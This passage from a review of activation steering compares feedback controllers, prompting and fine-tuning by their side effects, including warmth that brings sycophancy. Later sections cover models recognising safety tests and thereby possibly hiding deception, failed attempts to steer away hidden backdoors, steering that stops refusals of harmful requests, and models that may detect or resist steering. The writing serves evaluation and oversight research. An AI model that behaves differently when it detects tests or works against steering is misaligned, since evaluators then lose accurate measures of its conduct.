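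The paper reports that useful steering survives in practice, though it accepts that in theory, training a model to ignore steering would remove the wanted effect as well. It notes that the model's unsteered performance is hard to maintain. The operator must choose the range of training vectors, and there is little reason to expect the model to tolerate very different ones. The method also requires retraining, which steering normally avoids.

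### PID steering

Industrial controllers often respond to the current error, the total of past errors, and how fast the error is changing. Engineers call this PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind COAST, applied it across the layers of a model, so that depth takes the place of time.

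Their error, r(k), is the gap at layer k between the average activation on examples of the desired behaviour and the average on examples of the undesired one. The steering vector for that layer is

u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where the three K's are fixed numbers. The first term alone is the usual difference of means.

A correction that responds only to the current error can leave a permanent gap. Suppose it removes half of the remaining gap at each layer, and the layer then adds 1 back. The gap settles at 2, because half of 2 is the 1 that the layer adds back. The second term is a running total of the gap that grows as long as a gap remains, so it can eventually offset what the layer adds even when the current error is zero. It tends to overshoot first, and the third term limits the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B and in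 an untrained model with 150 layers.

On 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, PID steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. Without its two extra terms, the method reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The full method's advantage of 0.2 to 0.5 points is suggestive at most. On the separate task of making models answer harmful requests, PID steering beat the difference of means by 1.6 to 5.8 points in five models.

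Performance fell only slightly. MMLU scores dropped by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 9% and 6%. Performance fell nearly as much in the version without the extra terms, so they accounted for little of the loss.

Skifstad and colleagues object that PID steering is effectively an open-loop method. The formula supports this objection, because both averages in r(k) come from training prompts. The vectors are therefore fixed before the user types anything, and a prompt that already has plenty of the desired feature gets the same push as one that has none. PID steering does take account of what earlier layers did to the training examples, but this makes it a better way of setting a mechanical link between aileron and rudder rather than a yaw damper, which responds to yaw during flight.

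### Feedback from the model's activations

Skifstad and colleagues built a controller that does measure the model as it runs. At each layer, they take the difference of means, scale it to length one, and call the result v. The dot product v·z with the current activation z is the reading, and the operator sets a target β* for it. The controller adds

u = (β* − v·z) K v

If the target is 5 and the reading is 3, the push is proportional to the difference, 2. If the reading is 5, there is no push, and if it is 6, the push reverses.

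The researchers calculate the matrix K in advance for each layer, using the linear-quadratic regulator, a method from 1960 that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes. The method takes all the layers into account, including what later layers will do to a push made now. The calculation needs each layer's Jacobian, but the Jacobians are similar enough across prompts that the researchers can calculate K once and reuse it. The feedback still works on every prompt because the controller takes a new reading each time.

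The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations in their tests, which included a retest of PID steering. The fourth row shows results for a PID controller they adapted to use live readings.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Plain addition | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| PID steering, fixed in advance | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID with live readings | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
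| Linear-quadratic controller | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Live readings made hardly any difference to PID steering in the two smaller models. They made a large difference in Qwen because the fixed version did not work there at all. The two versions also set their targets differently, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement. The linear-quadratic controller had the lowest toxicity in every model. Plain addition came close in Qwen, but it lowered the MMLU score from 79.4 to 61.2, while the controller lowered it only to 78.5.

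The controller's main drawback in these tests was that it made the text less natural. Perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26 in Gemma, more than with any other method, and from 6.74 to 8.35 in Llama.

Steering for truthfulness had a different side effect. The researchers used questions based on common misconceptions and calculated a score by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative answers.

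| | Truthful and informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

The gains are large, but both Qwen models lost about 7 points on MMLU. The controller could not correct for this loss because it measured only the feature it was steering. A competing method, ODESteer, reached 71.6 on truthfulness in Qwen-2.5-14B and left MMLU at 78.1, so an operator who cared about general knowledge might well prefer it. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for the main score rather than MMLU, so other settings might offer a better compromise.

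This kind of feedback resembles an autopilot that can bank the wings to exactly 15 degrees but lets the nose swing freely because it has no yaw sensor. The comparison is an inference from the analogy, but it fits the results, in which feedback tightly controls the steered behaviour but not the side effects.

### Trials on robots

Robots are convenient for testing feedback because an experimenter can measure their movements directly, without a judge model. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a model that moves a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They selected ten neurons related to motion and tried to make the arm move higher or faster during simulated tasks.

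Earlier work had set such neurons to a fixed value. Babu and colleagues instead let a PID controller adjust the value at every moment according to the gap between the arm's actual height or speed and a target. They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = steering score + λ × task success

λ sets how much weight finishing the task gets. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of tasks. The height score combines how far the arm rises above a threshold with how long it stays there.

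| | Height score | Tasks completed | Speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 96.2 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Fixed value, strongest setting | 106.7 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 97.7 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Trained controller | 96.1 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Both controllers kept the success rate, but they barely changed the arm's height or speed, although the targets were twice the starting height and 30 cm/s. Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves task success while still steering effectively, but on these tasks only the claim about task success is convincing. A correction is not much use if it avoids the side effect by removing the steering. Average speed is an imperfect measure because the arm has to stop to grasp things, but a score that counted only fast movement showed no improvement either.

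A second set of simulated tasks gave better results. The unsteered arm averaged 16.9 cm/s and completed 40% of the tasks. The trained controller raised the speed to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate to 48.9%, while the strongest fixed setting reached 25.2 cm/s but completed only 14.9%. So in some cases feedback can allow some steering while keeping performance good. But the trained controller needs separate training for each task, and it did worse when training started from scratch rather than from the PID controller's settings.

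Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, adapted the linear-quadratic controller to models that predict future video along with a robot's actions. These models often fail if someone moves the camera or changes the gripper's starting position, or if the images are noisy. The researchers found the direction that separates activations under normal and disturbed conditions, then steered the model back towards normal. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, with margins of error of about 4 or 5 points.

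| | Unsteered | Fixed push | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy images | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, noisy images | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

In Cosmos-Policy, feedback worked better than the fixed push for two of the three disturbances. The exception was image noise, where normal and disturbed activations were so separate that a fixed push worked well. Hong and colleagues found much weaker separation in LingBot-VA, so they expected steering to help less, and it did. With noisy images, the fixed push lowered that model's score by 21 points, while feedback lowered it by 3.

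This is the clearest evidence that feedback can reduce a side effect without measuring it. A fixed push keeps acting after the steered feature has reached its target, and the excess does damage without benefit. A controller that measures only the steered feature can avoid this excess, but it can't avoid the side effects of the steering needed to reach the target, such as the MMLU loss in the truthfulness tests.

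### The missing sensor for side effects

The controllers differ mainly in what they measure while the model runs.

| Controller | Measurement |
|---|---|
| PID steering | None, because its vectors come from averages over training prompts |
| Skifstad and colleagues | The strength of the steered feature at each layer |
| Babu and colleagues, PID | The height or speed of the robot's arm |
| Babu and colleagues, trained | The activations of ten neurons, its own last adjustment, and the time elapsed |
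| Hong and colleagues | The strength of the feature that separates normal from disturbed conditions |

No published controller for a language model appears to measure an off-target behaviour and correct it. Babu and colleagues' trained controller comes closest, because its reward included task success, which is not what it steers. But it used task success only during training, and once in use it doesn't measure whether the task is going well. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a method that similarly learns from the rewards of a group of robots how to adjust their activations to the situation.

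The parts for such a controller exist. Skifstad and colleagues note that their controller can track several features at once, each with its own target, and they give examples of text with two concepts. An operator could set a higher target for brevity and a second target that holds expertise at its usual reading, which would act as a yaw damper.

The earlier calculation with *ORBIT*'s vectors for concise and expert answers, whose cosine was −0.45, suggests how this would work. Under the same assumptions, the controller pushes 1 unit towards brevity, which lowers the expertise reading by 0.45. It then pushes 0.45 units towards expertise, which lowers brevity by 0.20, and so on. The corrections shrink each time, and the pushes add up to 1.25 units of brevity and 0.56 of expertise, the same strengths the equations gave. The controller would reach them without anyone first measuring a cross-effect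 matrix, and it could reach different strengths on a prompt where the side effect was different.

The main obstacle is the sensor, because holding a reading steady helps only if the behaviour follows the reading. Ong and colleagues' probes tracked the measured side effects poorly. Skifstad and colleagues had a related problem when they used their controller to stop Gemma-2-9B from refusing harmful requests. Explicit refusals fell from 100% to zero, but the model gave harmful answers to only 14% of the requests and otherwise avoided the subject. When they applied the feedback to every token in the prompt instead of only the last, the share of harmful answers rose to 77%. They suspect that the first result was weak because the last token's activation did not fully capture the behaviour, not because the controller was at fault.

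The operator would also need to choose a value at which to hold the off-target reading. Sideslip should always be zero in coordinated flight, but the right level of expertise varies from answer to answer. A reply to a child should sound simpler than a reply to an engineer, and a controller that held expertise at its average would work against this difference. Language models have no obvious equivalent of the filter that stops a yaw damper from opposing a turn.

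One possible solution is to run an unsteered copy of the model alongside the steered one and use its reading as the target. This would roughly double the computation, and the two answers would soon differ, so their readings could no longer be compared word by word. The copy could read the steered answer instead of writing its own, but its readings would then reflect any side effect already in the text. If the answer had started to sound less expert, the target would fall too, and the controller would correct only part of the loss.

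## Comparisons with prompting and training, and reports from use

Instead of steering, an operator who wants briefer or warmer answers can write an instruction, which is easy to try, or train the model, which can change it permanently. If either method produces the behaviour with fewer side effects, the operator has little reason to work out a correction for a steering vector. Comparing the methods also helps to locate the coupling between two behaviours. A side effect that appears with a vector but not with an instruction probably comes from the vector, while one that appears with every method probably comes from the model.

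### Steering against a written instruction

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest comparison, a set of tests called SteerScope. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, applied to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, and most were tested on 500 concepts. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

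Eleven of the suite's 15 metrics measure side effects, including relevance to the request, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. The researchers put all eleven on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the losses relative to the unsteered model. Three others cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

The main prompting method began each request with a short instruction that a language model had written for the concept. In both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than this prompting method did without causing more side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became clearer. A-PSR, one of the best steering methods, acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, but worsened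 the side-effect metrics by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

The table shows results for 50 of the concepts in Gemma-2-9B. All figures are changes in points on scales from 0 to 2. The first figure in each cell is for English requests, and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
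| Tailored instruction | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 → 1.46 | 0.51 → 0.70 | −0.03 → −0.12 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| S-PSR, its single-layer version | 1.22 → 1.15 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.14 → 0.09 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 → 1.32 | 0.44 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.20 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 → 1.24 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |

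The wording of an instruction matters a great deal. The fixed instruction told the model to include the concept even if it made no sense, and it reduced relevance in English more than twice as much as A-PSR did, for about the same gain in concept. A good steering method can therefore do less harm than a blunt prompt, at least to relevance. The usual difference of means did poorly, losing almost as much in relevance as it gained in concept.

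Giving all eleven metrics equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the results with a million random sets of weights and counted how often another method beat the tailored instruction on both concept and side effects. When the weights were drawn uniformly from all possible sets, this happened in less than 0.2% of cases. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, it happened in 11% of cases for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that does better than the instruction.

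Recalculation can't fix the other limits. Both models are small, and the single-layer methods acted only at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through one model but only halfway through the other. Working a concept into unrelated answers is also quite different from making a model brief or warm. Finally, the side-effect score is an average, so gains can cancel losses. SteeringSafety's squared measure prevents this.

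The suite may also understate the damage from steering. Five of its eleven side-effect metrics use only the probabilities the model assigns to a list of possible answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice tests can miss steering's effects on a model's written answers.

### Side effects that grow in other languages

Changing the language from English usually left the intended effect about the same but made the side effects larger. Of the 13 methods that had enough effect in English to compare in Gemma-2-2B, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages. The difference of means, for example, raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

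A fixed correction would work poorly across languages, much as a rudder link tuned for one speed works poorly at another. If a compensating vector had the same effect in every language, one that exactly offset the lost relevance in English would offset less than half of the loss in the other languages. But language is easy to detect, so an operator could keep a separate correction for each one. The tailored instruction also reduced relevance more outside English, but the loss remained small.

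### Gains that reverse with the vector

Weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors and measured MMLU in Gemma-2-2B, some of the gains disappeared and others became losses. If any small disturbance had been enough to help, reversing the vectors should have made no difference. They conclude that the injected concept and the tested ability are coupled in a particular direction. They ran this test on only one metric in one model, so it is unclear how common such couplings are.

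Testing a vector in both directions also allows an operator to divide a side effect into two parts. If Δ(α) is the change in a score at strength α, then

signed part = [Δ(α) − Δ(−α)] / 2

unsigned part = [Δ(α) + Δ(−α)] / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak push raises a score by 2 points and the reverse push lowers it by 4. The signed part is 3 and the unsigned part is −1. For small pushes, the signed part grows in proportion to the strength, while the unsigned part grows with its square. At twice the strength they would be 6 and −4, for a gain of 2. At four times the strength they would be 12 and −16, for a loss of 4.

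This would explain why weak steering can help while strong steering in the same direction does harm. A compensating vector can cancel the signed part of the side effects, which the linear account describes. But it would probably add to the unsigned part, because that damage comes from pushing the model at all, and the compensating vector is a second push.

### Whether the coupling belongs to the vector or the model

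In the linear account, a side effect is α r·(Wv). The operator chooses v, while r and W come from the model, so every side effect depends on both the operator's choice and the model. The practical question is how much of the side effect would go away if the operator chose a different intervention.

SteerScope suggests that much of the relevance lost through steering can be avoided. S-PSR, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 all act at layer 20, and in English they raised the concept score in Gemma-2-9B by nearly the same amount, between 1.22 and 1.25 points. But ReFT-r1 lowered relevance by 0.91 points and S-PSR by only 0.33, so about two-thirds of ReFT-r1's loss was avoidable without changing the model or the layer. The tailored instruction raised the concept score somewhat less but reduced relevance by almost nothing, so expressing the concept doesn't itself require much loss.

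Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, reached a similar conclusion about general ability. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written request, such as "be funny", into changes to a few sparse-autoencoder features. They applied it for 14 traits while two Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge gave each answer two scores out of 5, one for how well it showed the trait and one for coherence.

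| | Trait | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, instruction | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, instruction | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

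Auto Steer produced more of each trait on average than the instruction did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The losses varied widely between traits. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from broken formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

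Sprejer and colleagues attribute the harm to the steering mechanism rather than the traits, since instructing the model to show the same traits did no harm. That is plausible but not certain, because the instructions had little effect, raising the average trait score by only 0.02 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A fair comparison would weaken Auto Steer until it raised trait scores by the same amount as the instructions, but the researchers tested only its default strength.

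Adding the instruction to Auto Steer recovered 37% of the lost accuracy in the smaller model and 46% in the larger one. In the smaller model the traits also became stronger, so the recovery didn't come from undoing the steering. A written instruction might therefore serve as a rudder without increasing the size of the push on the activations. This is an inference from the analogy, since the researchers did not add the instruction to repair anything.

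### Training a model to be warm

The link between warmth and sycophancy is harder to attribute to the method. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite the 3,667 replies in a set of real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

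On four sets of factual questions, the warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Without a stated belief, the gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user showed deference to the model.

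Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls that steering experiments often lack. Warm models gave shorter answers, but the average increase in errors fell only to 7.0 points after controlling for length. Standard tests would again have missed most of the problem, because scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU in Llama 8B, and the models still refused harmful requests.

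The researchers also trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Training itself therefore did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The direction of the change in warmth seems to matter, as it did with the reversed vectors, though cold training reduced errors less consistently than warm training increased them.

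Instructions to be warm had similar but smaller effects, which varied between models and tasks. When users stated wrong beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B. Warmth and agreement with the user are linked under both training and prompting, and the earlier trial in which steering against sycophancy removed warmth suggests they are linked under steering too. A cleaner steering vector probably wouldn't remove this link entirely, because much of it appears to come from the model itself.

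The link between warmth and error may still be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from human conversations in which kindness and honesty conflict, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. If this worked, it would be more like redesigning an aircraft to produce less adverse yaw than correcting the yaw with rudder.

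Training can also supply the steering direction. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. The result is a direction in the model's weights instead of its activations. It can alter sycophancy and often generalises further than activation steering. Wider generalisation helps the intended behaviour, but it could also carry side effects to more kinds of prompt.

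### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

Reports from use describe what happens when people apply steering to practical problems, usually without the controls of a planned comparison. In the best-known recent case, which did not start out as steering, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, better at mathematics without training it (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

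The small model's main problem was that it often got stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93% of its answers on the test reached the length limit before it gave a result. Barry (2026) reports in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the edit reduced this share to 33%. Scores also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on school mathematics and from 21.0% to 62.3% on following instructions.

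Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra had in effect rediscovered activation steering. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible fault but did not say how to fix it. Astra wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction for looping, and changed the weights that produce the output of certain layers.

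A little algebra shows why an edit like this amounts to steering. Suppose part of a layer multiplies a list of numbers a by a matrix M and adds the result to the activation. If an edit changes M to M + vsᵀ, the layer adds

Ma + (s·a)v

The second term is a steering vector v with strength s·a, so the strength depends on what the model is processing. Wang and colleagues likewise describe Astra's edit as a push in a fixed direction whose strength varies linearly with the current activations. They improved the repair further by training the part that sets the strength. The edit responds to a live signal, so it is closer to a yaw damper than to a fixed link.

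Barry likewise found that a steering vector has the same effect as the edit. He also matched the edit while changing about an eighth as many weights, by solving two optimisation problems. Each took about a minute, whereas Astra had searched for about eight hours.

The improvement in following instructions is a welcome side effect. Removing the looping probably helped everywhere because looping had spoiled answers of every kind. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The case is therefore good evidence that steering can remove a fault, but weaker evidence that it can add an ability or separate two behaviours. Scores for mathematics and following instructions also wouldn't show whether the repaired model avoids repetition that a user wants, such as a song's chorus.

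The size of the gain may have other explanations. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) mentions an audit in which changes to the model's settings also recovered much of its performance. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the eight experiments in the original post vary in strength, with some covering thousands of trials and others resting on three or four correct answers. He also credits its creators with releasing complete logs, which let outsiders check the work.

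### Steering during safety evaluations

In 2024, Anthropic steered its own model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to see whether this could reduce social bias. According to a summary by Sprejer and colleagues, steering had unpredictable effects outside its target and made the text less coherent at extreme strengths.

A newer reason to steer is that models increasingly recognise safety tests. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, struggled to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 because the model identified many of the tests. In February 2026, Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can try to get around this by steering against the model's representation of being tested. Prompting is a poor substitute because telling the model "this is not a test" may itself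 suggest one.

Side effects make it harder to interpret tests that use steering. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of test conversations, and in 8% when an evaluator steers it to be less aware of being tested. The extra 6 points could be behaviour that the model shows only when it sees no sign of a test. They could also be a side effect of steering, since even a vector for JSON output made models answer harmful requests more often. If unrelated vectors that disturbed the model just as much also raised the rate to 7%, only 1 of the 6 points could be attributed to the change in test awareness.

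A compensating vector would be hard to use here because the evaluator is steering to find out how often the model would deceive without test awareness, and so has no known rate to restore. Comparing the vector with other vectors is a better safeguard than trying to correct its side effects. These conclusions are inferred from the analogy and do not describe any developer's procedure.

A direction that detects a behaviour may also fail to control it. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models, but this worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone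 checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

### Models that counteract steering

Every correction so far assumes that the model does not resist steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this may not last. It cites evidence that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, can recover from steering partway through an answer. It also cites findings that models can detect steering to a small degree, and that fine-tuning can improve this fairly easily. More capable models are generally better at spotting mistakes in their own text, so steering would have to be stronger to keep working. Eventually, steering strong enough to work might also ruin the text.

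In a small experiment on this, the post's author subtracted the activations for "hawk" from those for "owl", then steered Gemma 3 models of several sizes as they answered a question about what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The author measured the damage with five simple programming questions. Steering could make the smaller models answer "owl" while they still programmed reasonably well, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same narrowing of the usable range as size increased.

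This is weak evidence for active resistance. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across layers, so steering at one point can't override them. Replies to the post raise similar doubts, noting that the method was the simplest available and suggesting steering at more layers. False facts may also be unusually hard to steer towards. A model has much less reason to reject steering towards brevity, because a brief answer isn't wrong.

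The comparison with aircraft fits redundancy better than detection. Redundancy is a little like a tail fin, whose resistance an engineer can measure and allow for. A model that had learned to detect steering could respond differently depending on the subject or on what it had already written, and new training could change its response.

Even passive recovery could make side effects worse. If a model recovers from a steered false statement but not from the loss of fluency that came with it, the operator has to steer harder for the same result, which damages fluency more. A narrower usable range also leaves less room for a second vector. The earlier brevity correction needed strengths of 1.18 and 0.59, so it would fail in a model whose text broke down before reaching them.
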